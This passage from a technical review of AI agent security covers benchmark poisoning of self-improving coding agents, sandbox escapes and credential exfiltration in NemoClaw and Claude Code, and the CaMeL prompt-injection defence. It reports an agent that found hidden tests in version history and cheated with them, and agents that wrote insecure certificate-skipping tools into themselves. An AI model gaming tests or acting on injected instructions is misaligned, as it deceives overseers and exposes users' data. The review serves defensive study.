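where α is the version's score, m is the average of the three highest scores, and n is the number of working versions it has already produced. Suppose the archive holds three versions that pass one, three and five of the five tasks, and none has produced another version yet. Then m is 0.6, and the version that passes all five is about 55 times as likely to become a parent as the version that passes one. On the poisoned set, a version can pass all five only by leaving certificates unchecked.

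Each run lasted 12 generations for the Darwin Gödel Machine, four for SICA and five for Hyperagents. The researchers then had an evolved agent from each run solve ten tasks it had not seen before, three times each. The tasks involved fetching data from ordinary public addresses with valid certificates. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 solutions turned the check off.

| Agent | Language model | After poisoned runs | After clean runs |
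|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | not reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

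Each group of 30 solutions came from a single evolved agent, so counting runs gives a better measure of the attack's reliability than counting solutions. The attack worked in seven of the 11 poisoned runs, including all five on SICA and Hyperagents, whose prompts the researchers had not changed. None of the eight clean runs produced an agent that turned the check off.

With Qwen3.5, the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself a tool that supplies code for HTTPS requests with the check turned off, and used it in 59 of its 60 solutions. SICA and Hyperagents instead added instructions to their own prompts. With Sonnet 4.5, SICA added an instruction to provide a way to turn the check off "when needed", but then turned it off in every solution.

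The contaminated agents did much the same on larger tasks in which the connection was a minor detail, such as installing a package or looking for an update. They turned the check off in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the task mentioned HTTPS, and in 10 to 15 when the only clue was the web address. The seed agents never turned the check off.

SICA's committee of three language-model reviewers examines each proposed change, but it did not block these instructions. In the Qwen3.5 runs, all three reviewers endorsed turning the check off in every case and objected only to the change's complexity and testing. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent described the behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The committee recommended simpler wording, and the agent continued to turn the check off.

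### Where the attack failed

The attack did not work on the Darwin Gödel Machine as released. In preliminary tests, the agent proposed general improvements, such as better file editing, and never a tool that would reproduce insecure code. Roesner and Kohno therefore rewrote part of the diagnosis prompt, which the attacker in their scenario could not have done. They removed guidance to prefer general abilities over fixes for particular tasks, and encouraged tools that generate reusable code.

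Even then, only one of three language models produced a contaminated agent. In one run, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that skipped certificate checks by default, but it never used the tool on the held-out tasks. Sonnet 4.5 tried to fix the certificate errors safely in one run, and in the other it wrote a tool that skipped the checks only on request.

The researchers had also begun with five kinds of vulnerability and dropped three after early trials on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine. They first checked whether the seed agent wrote the insecure code on poisoned tasks but not on clean ones. They then ran the diagnosis step repeatedly to see whether it would propose a tool containing the vulnerability. For the two most promising kinds, they also tested whether the agent would build the tool. The table adds together the results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5.

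| Vulnerability | Insecure on poisoned tasks | Insecure on clean tasks | Proposals containing it | Tools containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access check | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 80 | not tested |
| Use of `eval` on input | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 80 | not tested |
| Unchecked redirects | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | not tested |
| Certificate check off | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 21 of 80 | 41 of 48 |
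| Backdoor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 11 of 48 |

The seed agent used `eval` in every solution to the poisoned tasks, which required a function to calculate spreadsheet-style formulas. But the diagnosis step almost never carried `eval` into a new tool. For example, it might propose a formula calculator but specify a safe one. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one with certificates because safe code also passed the formula tasks, so the agent gained nothing by keeping `eval`. The researchers do not claim that a different poisoned benchmark would also fail to get `eval` into new tools.

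The backdoor was a hidden option that made a program return all its records instead of the one requested. Even when the tests required it, only one of two Qwen3.5 runs on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that added it to held-out solutions, and that agent did so in 12 of 30. One run each on SICA and Hyperagents produced no such agent. The models tended to treat the backdoor as specific to the programs they were given, whereas programmers commonly turn off certificate checks.

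Two later benchmarks were more effective. One taught agents to skip the signature check on login tokens, which would let an attacker forge them. After one run each, the modified Darwin Gödel Machine did this in 43 of 48 held-out solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. The other concerned YAML, a format for configuration files. Python's least restrictive YAML loader can run code hidden in the file, much as pickle could in smolagents. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine used this loader in all 30 solutions, so anyone who could give those programs a configuration file could make them run code. SICA used a less dangerous loader, though still riskier than the safe one, in 9 solutions, and Hyperagents used it in 23.

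Every task in these benchmarks was poisoned. A more realistic attack on a well-known benchmark would hide a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of ordinary ones, and nobody knows whether that would have the same effect. The researchers knew of no one using these three agents to write software for real use.

### Limiting what an agent learns from a test

The guidance that protected the Darwin Gödel Machine was meant to stop the agent from overfitting (learning tricks that work only on the benchmark), not to improve security. A poisoned benchmark depends on overfitting, so the guidance also hindered the attacker. SICA just tells its agent to become better at writing code, and the first Hyperagents prompt invites changes to any part of the program.

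The prompt is probably not the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack in the Darwin Gödel Machine even after the researchers removed the guidance. The attack succeeded against the same model in SICA and Hyperagents. This suggests that the harness matters a good deal and that choosing a strong model is not enough. Sonnet 4.5 was among the best models in late 2025, though newer ones may do better.

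None of the three systems had an explicit security rule in its prompt, but a developer could add one. In Hyperagents, however, the agent can edit its own prompts, so it might delete the rule if doing so raised its score. The rule would be safer in a part of the system that the agent cannot change. Zhang and colleagues suggested a similar safeguard for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an unmodifiable component could evaluate the rest of the system and stop it.

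Hyperagents keeps its scoring and tasks out of the agent's reach, partly to prevent cheating, but this does not help if the tasks came from an attacker. Roesner and Kohno recommend combining any outside benchmark with a trusted one that rewards secure code. In SICA's formula, s would then also depend on tests the developer wrote.

Keeping the answers secret is also difficult. In early trials of Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and reference solutions in the project's version history and used them to cheat. This made the agent easier to contaminate, because the poisoned solutions contained the vulnerability. The researchers removed the history from the agent's container, and the Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem and the fix.

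Another option is to remove the benchmark from the self-improvement cycle. Ren and colleagues built ELITE, an agent that improves without testing each new version on tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, almost as high as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Removing the benchmark would prevent attacks through poisoned benchmarks, though an attacker might try to poison whatever the agent learns from instead.

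### Trying to remove the contamination

Thompson's compiler actively put its hidden code back. Nothing does that in a contaminated agent, and the tool or instruction is there in the agent's files for anyone to read. It might therefore disappear as the agent continues to change. Roesner and Kohno tested this by taking one contaminated agent from each system and letting it evolve further on four different benchmarks:

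| Further benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine (changed prompt, Qwen3.5) | SICA (Qwen3.5) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks again | 29 of 30 insecure | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean version of the tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks that penalise this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The contamination survived all six runs on the clean and general security benchmarks. Clean tasks gave the agents no reason to remove it, since code that skips the certificate check also works when the certificate is valid. The researchers had added a certificate task to the general benchmark, CWEval, but it didn't mention HTTPS. The agents often solved it without using the contaminated tool or instruction, so the test put little pressure on them to change.

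Only the benchmark designed against this flaw helped much, and a defender would need to know what the attacker had done to write one. Even with it, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA made the instruction conditional, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but sometimes still used the old one. Each result comes from a single run.

The researchers also added a security reviewer to SICA's committee and told it to veto unsafe changes. In the first generation, the reviewer reasoned that turning the check off was acceptable because the agent would otherwise fail the tests, and half of the held-out solutions were then insecure. In the second, it required the agent to try a checked connection first, and all the solutions were safe. The veto might be more dependable if the software enforced it and did not show the reviewer the benchmark score. Security-related task names did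 not reliably prevent insecure code either. One contaminated Hyperagents version turned off the check even when writing a function called `secure_fetch`.

### Why a container does not address this

The researchers tested each version in a Docker container, and the attack worked without anything escaping. A container limits only what code can do while inside it, and there the code just fetched data from a test server. The danger is the improved agent, which its developers deliberately take out of the container because producing it was the purpose of the run.

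Suppose a company then uses that agent to write the exchange-rate program for its travel costs. The program has its certificate check turned off, but it works and passes ordinary tests, and the company installs it on its own computers. Running the agent in a container while it writes the program would make no difference, since the program is what the company asked for.

Someone therefore has to check what the agent produces, as well as the benchmark and the agent's own changes. Roesner and Kohno expect standard code-scanning tools to catch a disabled certificate check easily, but think attackers would move to subtler flaws. If a scan finds a flaw, developers can use the archive to restore the last version from before the poisoned benchmark and discard later versions and their descendants. This is likely to be more reliable than trying to train the flaw away.

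## NemoClaw and Claude Code: sandboxes around the whole agent

Unlike the poisoned benchmarks, most of the other attacks needed code to reach something off-limits, such as a settings file, a stored password or the attacker's server. An operating-system sandbox can block that access.

The sandbox relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, contact another computer or start a second program, and the kernel blocks any call the sandbox's policy does not allow. Disguised code got past Flowise's validator, but disguise doesn't help here because the code must still make the same system call.

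The file rules might allow the spreadsheet agent to read the folder of travel costs and write to one output folder. The network rules might let it contact only an exchange-rate service. The process rules control which programs it can start, how many can run at once and what privileges they have.

The file and network rules depend on each other. When Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, it explained that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's private keys, and one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

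### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares the main options:

| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and whatever files the policy allows | Very low |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders the operator connects | Low |
| Container with gVisor | Limited access to the kernel, and any connected folders | Medium to high |
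| Virtual machine | The hardware, and any connected folders | High |

A process sandbox restricts an ordinary program on the user's computer. macOS has one built in, called Seatbelt, and a tool called bubblewrap does a similar job on Linux. A container goes further and gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network. In both cases the program's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape the sandbox or container.

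gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls itself before they reach the host's kernel. Pure calculation runs at almost full speed, but a program that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A virtual machine has a kernel of its own, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because they depend on the software that runs them and simulates their hardware. They can start quickly, though. Firecracker, a lightweight system, starts one in under 125 milliseconds.

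These differences matter when code tries to escape, but not for anything the operator has already given it access to. If the office manager shares their whole home folder with a virtual machine, code inside the machine can read the manager's private keys without escaping.

### NemoClaw and what Lasso found

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can write code, install packages and work unattended. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it held new skills for the user's approval. In March 2026, NVIDIA released NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*.

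An early edition of NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes the limits. The agent can write to its own workspace and a temporary folder, but system folders are read-only. It runs without administrator rights and can normally start at most 512 processes. OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection that the policy does not list, and each entry can name the programs allowed to use it. For example, the policy can let Git contact GitHub but block a Python script from doing the same. OpenShell checks a program's hash as well as its location, so replacing Git with another program of the same name does not work.

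*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026), written for the security company Lasso, reports two attacks on an early test version. In both, a user asked the agent to build a cryptocurrency price tracker using an outside project or package. When the agent installed the outside software, the installation ran the attacker's code inside the sandbox.

In one test, the code sent OpenClaw's configuration file, which contained passwords and keys, to a GitHub project that the attacker controlled. OpenClaw recognised the code as malicious only after the file had been sent. In the other, the code sent out a record of recent commands through the chat service Discord and scheduled itself to run again every few minutes, so deleting the package would not have stopped it. It also added an instruction to `SOUL.md`, which holds the agent's rules of behaviour. The agent reads this file at the start of every session,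 according to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*.

The attacker's code never got out of the sandbox. "No policy was violated," Pearl writes, because the connections it used were ones the policy allowed. Let K be the private data worth stealing, F the files that code in the sandbox can read, E the outside services it can contact, and A the services where an attacker can collect what arrives. The sandbox prevents theft if

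K ∩ F = ∅ or E ∩ A = ∅

Both conditions failed. The configuration file was in K and F. GitHub was in E because programmers need it, and in A because anyone can open an account there. The rule about which programs could contact GitHub did not help, because the malicious code used a permitted one.

Pearl had to change four settings before the tests, including one that made Discord usable. Three of the four addressed known gaps that later versions fixed, and the changes resemble those an ordinary user would have made. The report shows that the attacks are possible but gives no success rate.

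NVIDIA replied that the findings were outside the scope of its disclosure programme, and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell "specifically for scenarios like the one described", to limit the impact of prompt injection. Pearl disagreed, since the attacks had stolen credentials. But Pearl also told TechTalks, for *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, that without the sandbox the first attack would have compromised the whole computer, including its cloud credentials and browser cookies. So the sandbox did limit the impact, but the theft of the keys is still a fair criticism, because they did not need to be in a file that the agent could read.

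NVIDIA's current documentation, *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, describes a better way to handle the keys to commercial AI models. OpenShell keeps them outside the sandbox and adds them to outgoing requests. The documentation also warns that each permitted address "is a potential data exfiltration path".

### Instructions the agent is allowed to change

NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) states that even an agent under an attacker's influence "cannot relax its own policy". NemoClaw's network policy is outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot write. This is an advantage over Copilot and Kiro, which could edit the files that limited them.

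The agent's instructions are inside the sandbox. The same NVIDIA page describes OpenClaw's configuration folder as immutable, but the documentation says the folder is writable by default and lists relying on it as a boundary among common mistakes. The kernel treats `SOUL.md` like any other file in a folder the agent may write to, and does not distinguish between a new line from the user and one from an attacker.

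An operator could make the file read-only. Pearl pointed out to TechTalks that many people use OpenClaw because they can tell it to update its own instructions, and that moving such changes to a separate tool would make it slower and clumsier. That seems a minor drawback for an assistant that handles company accounts. NVIDIA advises operators who leave the folder writable to watch for changes, and to rebuild the sandbox from trusted files if they suspect an attack. Restarting the same sandbox would keep the altered instructions.

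The sandbox itself also needs updates. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) records a flaw in OpenShell, with a severity score of 9.9, that could let an attacker escape the sandbox. The next day, in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told users to install the available updates. SiliconANGLE reported another flaw outside the sandbox, in the server that runs the agent's model on the user's computer. A single visit to a malicious website could give an attacker control of that server.

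### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which is off by default according to Anthropic's documentation, covers only the shell commands that the agent runs and the programs those commands start. Claude's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full privileges.

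Inside the sandbox, a command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. By default it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks access to them. It has no direct network connection, so its traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed destinations. The list starts empty, and a new destination normally needs approval from the user or a classifier.

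Some commands fail under these limits, so Claude can ask to run them again outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, this may happen without a permission prompt. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, as on a Linux computer that lacks bubblewrap. Both defaults are convenient but become risky when the agent works unattended, such as overnight, and administrators can switch them off.

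Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the built-in sandbox as insufficient on its own for unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate process sandbox, which puts the file tools, hooks and MCP servers behind the same limits.

### A settings file that did not exist yet

Claude Code's sandbox also blocks writes to protected paths, much as Kiro asks before changing them. OSV's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), which reproduces the advisory for CVE-2026-25725, describes a flaw in an early version. On Linux, the sandbox did not properly protect a project's main settings file if the file was missing when Claude Code started. Because the folder around it was writable, malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run outside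 the sandbox, with the host's privileges, the next time Claude Code started.

The advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 7.7. NIST's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (2026) confirms the cause and lists version 2.1.2 as the fix. The developers had understood the danger, since they had explicitly made a second settings file in the same folder read-only. But they protected only files that already existed, and they needed to protect every filename that Claude Code would look for at the next start. Many projects have no settings file, so this situation is common.

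On Linux, Claude Code now handles protected files that don't exist by putting an empty, read-only placeholder at each protected name while a command runs. The separate process sandbox that Anthropic recommends for the whole agent still builds its list of protected files only at launch on Linux, so it does not cover a project that the agent downloads later. It also has to let Claude Code write to the user's settings folder, where the user must block the dangerous files individually. Anthropic advises reviewing everything writable after an unattended run.

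### Four measures and the harm each one limits

The same advice recurred through 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a version from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had attacked Claude Code in its auto mode. In this mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude's command.

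| Measure | Harm it limits | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Run unattended agents in a sandbox | Damage to the rest of the computer | Changes to the agent's own files and its work |
| Restrict outgoing connections | Sending data to strangers, fetching more malware | Leaks through a permitted service |
| Keep credentials out | Theft of passwords and keys | Misuse of an account while the agent runs |
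| Monitor the agent | A compromise that lasts for weeks | The first leak |

Credentials are the easiest part of K to remove from F, because a proxy outside the sandbox can add them to outgoing requests, as in OpenShell and Deno Sandbox. Claude Code can also give commands a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to destinations the user has approved. Anthropic wrote that credentials that never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated", regardless of who or what tries to do so (quoted in Willison, 2026).

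The proxy will still add the key to a harmful request if the destination is on its list. An agent with access to the company's GitHub account could delete a project without seeing the password, so the credentials should allow only what the task needs. The operator also can't remove the travel costs from F, because the agent has to read them, so only the limits on outgoing connections protect them.

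Those limits can also restrict what an agent does at an allowed address. For example, NemoClaw's standard rule for PyPI allows downloads but blocks publishing. Claude Code's proxy, by contrast, normally allows or blocks a connection based on the destination the program declares, and does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code may therefore be able to reach unlisted hosts, and suggests that users who need more certainty use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

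Monitoring is the weakest of the four against theft, since it usually discovers a leak afterwards. UT Austin's lecture *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* illustrates this with an agent that reviews a stranger's code and encounters an instruction to upload a private key. A saved copy of the project does not help, because restoring files does not undo the upload. A permission prompt helps if the user reads it. File limits stop the agent from reading the key, and network limits stop the upload. Monitoring is more useful against an altered `SOUL.md`, because an operator can repair the file.

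### What a sandbox cannot judge

The Lasso tests support Pearl's argument that a sandbox alone is not enough to defend an agent, but they do not support the stronger claim that sandboxes fail. Each repair to the smolagents interpreter fixed one escape, and someone then found another. If the whole agent runs in a container that holds no keys and can contact only one service, whoever finds the next escape gets only the container's contents and access to that service. The operator does not have to predict the flaw to limit the damage this way. To get more, an attacker needs a second flaw, in the container or the kernel.

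However, the policy restricts what the agent can do without checking whether its actions serve the user. Suppose the spreadsheet agent may edit the summary and email it to the finance department. If text in the supplier's comment cell leads it to increase the amount of one hotel bill and send the result, it has still used only a permitted file and a permitted address. A stricter policy could block this only by blocking the legitimate summary too.

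Pearl proposes adding a check on intent where data leaves the sandbox. Software would track which sensitive files the agent had read, and block data derived from a credential file if it was going to an unfamiliar server. In unclear cases, a second language model would compare the outgoing data with the user's original request. Pearl would save the slower check for outgoing data because sending it can't be undone, while files changed inside the sandbox can often be restored. Lasso sells security products for AI, and TechTalks reports no tests of the design.

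A test by Anthropic suggests that comparing outgoing data with the user's request would be less reliable than tracking the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that a phishing message persuaded an employee to ask Claude Code to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The transfer would have passed a second model's comparison because the user had asked for it. The tracking software would have been more likely to catch it, since it checks where data came from and where it is going.

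## CaMeL: an interpreter that tracks where data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), a Google DeepMind system that is also based on tracking data from its source to its destination. Like smolagents, CaMeL has a model write Python and runs it in its own restricted interpreter. Both interpreters control which operations the code can perform, but CaMeL's also controls which values each tool can receive, so it might let the agent email a colleague one file but not another.

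### Keeping the planner away from the data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to limit how far text in an agent's data can influence its actions, all of which also limit the tasks the agent can attempt. In the action-selector pattern, the model picks an action but never sees the result. The office manager's agent could open the travel spreadsheet this way but not summarise it. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data. The supplier's comment cell then can't add a call, but it can still change the contents of a planned one, such as the text of an email.

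CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model sees the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into variables, which the planning model can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

Debenedetti and colleagues noticed a weakness in this arrangement, and Willison (2025) acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the manager asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model correctly decides to send one email. But if someone has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent will send the document there even though the plan itself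 hasn't changed.

### From a request to a checked program

CaMeL handles the manager's request as follows:

1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a program in a small subset of Python. It does not see the notes.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns data, the interpreter stores the data with a label that records its source and who may read it.
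3. When the program needs a detail from the notes, the interpreter passes them to the quarantined model with a required format, such as an email address. The answer becomes another labelled value.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and either allows or denies the call.

A simplified version of the program might be:

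```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
details = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find Bob's address and the document he asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(details.document_name)
send_email(recipient=details.address, attachment=document)
```

The labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, follow values through the program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe their two main parts as Sources and Readers. If the program makes a value z from x and y, a cautious rule is

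Sources(z) = Sources(x) ∪ Sources(y)

Readers(z) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y)

so z counts as untrusted if either ingredient was, and only people who could read both may read it. Here the address comes from the notes, so it carries their label. The document does too, in addition to its own, because the program used the notes to choose it.

### One request and four sets of notes

Suppose the company has set these policies, and that its file store records who may read each file:

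| Tool | Policy |
|---|---|
| `find_notes` | Always allow |
| `fetch_file` | Always allow |
| `send_email` | Allow if the recipient may read the attachment. Otherwise, block salary records and ask the user about anything else |

Bob was at the meeting, so he may read the notes, and he may also read the budget he asked for. The program is the same in every case below, and the interpreter allows the first two tool calls each time. Only the last call differs:

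| What the notes contain | What the program tries to send | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest details | The budget, to Bob | Allowed |
| A stranger's address in place of Bob's | The budget, to the stranger | Referred to the user |
| A stranger's address and the name of the salary file | The salary records, to the stranger | Blocked |
| The name of an outdated budget that Bob may also read | The outdated budget, to Bob | Allowed |

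An added sentence telling the agent to delete the manager's files would have no effect, because the program contains no call that deletes anything. The outdated budget is sent because the policy controls who may receive a file but has no way to check whether it is the file Bob wanted. In the case that CaMeL refers to the user, the budget is safe only if the manager notices that the address isn't Bob's.

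### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give a precise statement of the protection. Let q be the user's request, d the tool descriptions and u the untrusted data. The planning model produces a program

p = plan(q, d)

and the interpreter runs p on u. An attacker who controls u can influence the values in p and which of its branches run, but cannot add a tool call that p does not contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. The policies add a separate guarantee that every call satisfies the rules for its tool.

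Both guarantees hold even if the quarantined model fails to recognise an attack, but they require the user's request, the planning model and the tools to be trustworthy. The second also requires correct labels and policies. If an attacker persuades the user to paste an instruction into the request, that instruction becomes part of q, and CaMeL treats it as the user's own.

The strength of the first guarantee depends on p. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model sometimes wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named, which was in effect a small interpreter for untrusted text inside CaMeL's interpreter. The plan then contained every tool the attacker might want, and two attacks succeeded this way with the policies switched off.

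The interpreter also has to track every dependency, and Garby and colleagues found that it did not. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as depending on the balance, even though anyone who sees "yes" learns that the balance is high. The interpreter could also treat an untrusted value as trusted when the value was placed inside a longer piece of text.

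CaMeL can also leak private data through its retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planning model for another one, and whether a policy stopped the previous attempt can reveal something about the data. One failure reveals little, but the loop is ordinary Python that CaMeL does not track, so an attacker might collect a secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, which reduces the leak but offers no formal guarantee.

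The CaMeL paper does not prove that its tracking is sound, and calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues give such a proof for a different system, a small programming language whose interpreter labels every value. Their computer-checked security proofs would rule out the errors they found in CaMeL's interpreter, but still assume that the data is labelled correctly.

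### Results and costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack tests. In the June 2025 version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Two attacks succeeded, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent had only quoted a hotel review containing text that the benchmark counts as a sign of a successful attack, so this was probably not a real failure.

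CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did with no defence.

The loss in completed tasks is not always as small as seven percentage points. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30.0% of ordinary tasks. The undefended agent completed 63.5%, but 30.7% of the attacks against it succeeded. CaMeL needs a capable planning model because that model has to write a correct program for data it will never see.

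CaMeL's program must know the format of the data in advance, for instance that the notes arrive as a list with a date in each entry, whereas an ordinary agent can look at what a tool returns and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add return formats to the tool descriptions, as the original researchers had. Most of the remaining failures happened because the agent could tell that it needed another step only after seeing some data. If the notes said that Bob's address was in his last email, an ordinary agent would search the inbox, but CaMeL could do so only if its program already included that search.

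Stronger models write better programs, so CaMeL lowers their completion rate less. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran these tests with no policies, so the loss came from planning in advance.

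Policies can cost as much again. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with two models:

| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Tasks completed with policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Attacks that succeeded with policies off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Attacks that succeeded with policies on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

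The completion rates are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, and some attack runs did not finish. Still, keeping the planning model away from the data alone stopped nearly all the attacks. In two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that no sensible program for the task would contain. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of tasks completed.

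Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like these overstate how much the defense hinders an agent. The protected agent must finish without human help, while the undefended one acts as if a person had approved everything it did. In practice, many agents ask before each important action, and labels can show which of those questions are unnecessary. This objection is fair for an agent that works beside its user, but it applies less to one that a company wants to run overnight, since a call that needs approval must wait until morning.

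### Policies, side channels and misleading text

The CaMeL paper does not claim to have solved prompt injection. It emphasises the burden of "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them", in a passage that Willison quotes. An overly strict policy also produces constant approval requests, which users may tire of reading. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, was "deeply nervous" about asking ordinary users to think about policies at all.

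In a company, administrators would probably write the rules. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that the rules are likely to become inconsistent when there are hundreds of tools, each with its own Python function. They suggest sorting actions by risk, so that reading a calendar needs only a basic check while a bank transfer needs strong approval. This would reduce the number of approval prompts, but someone would still have to decide which actions are dangerous.

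Another acknowledged limit is side channels, which are indirect signals, such as how long a program takes, that reveal private data without sending it. If a program fetches a public web page once for every name on a confidential list, the page's owner can learn the length of the list by counting the visits. An error that occurs only when a private value meets some condition can also reveal information about that value. Tallam and Miller propose capping such loops and making operations take the same time regardless of the data, which would slow the agent down.

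CaMeL also does not stop text from misleading a person. If the manager asks for a summary of the meeting, altered notes can make it false without any forbidden tool call. The summary might include a request to forward a file, and the manager might then do so by hand. Tallam and Miller propose scanning the agent's answers for suspicious instructions. That might catch crude cases, but it relies on the kind of fallible detector that CaMeL's design otherwise avoids. CaMeL could at least record that the summary came from the notes, so that the manager knows which document to check.

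### Tools created during a run

Accounts of CaMeL describe a fixed set of tools with known formats and policies. They give no procedure for handling a tool that the agent writes while it works, so a self-modifying agent would need additional rules.

Suppose the spreadsheet agent saves its routine for summarising travel costs. If the routine is written in CaMeL's restricted Python and calls only existing tools, the interpreter could run it like any other part of a program and check each call inside it. If the routine is ordinary Python that runs elsewhere, the interpreter has access only to its inputs and outputs. Someone would then have to decide how to label the result and which inputs the routine may receive. If the agent made those decisions itself, it would be writing its own permissions, as Copilot and Kiro could.

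CaMeL's planning model reads tool descriptions as trusted text, so an attacker's description of a third-party tool would reach the model that CaMeL is supposed to protect. Kiro's attackers added a new tool server to its list, and a CaMeL agent that accepted new servers in the same way would lose its guarantee. The source code in a shared skill library is equally untrusted. Keeping it from the planning model would prevent the copying that EvoMAL relied on, but it would also stop the agent from learning from the library's examples.

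### Several agents

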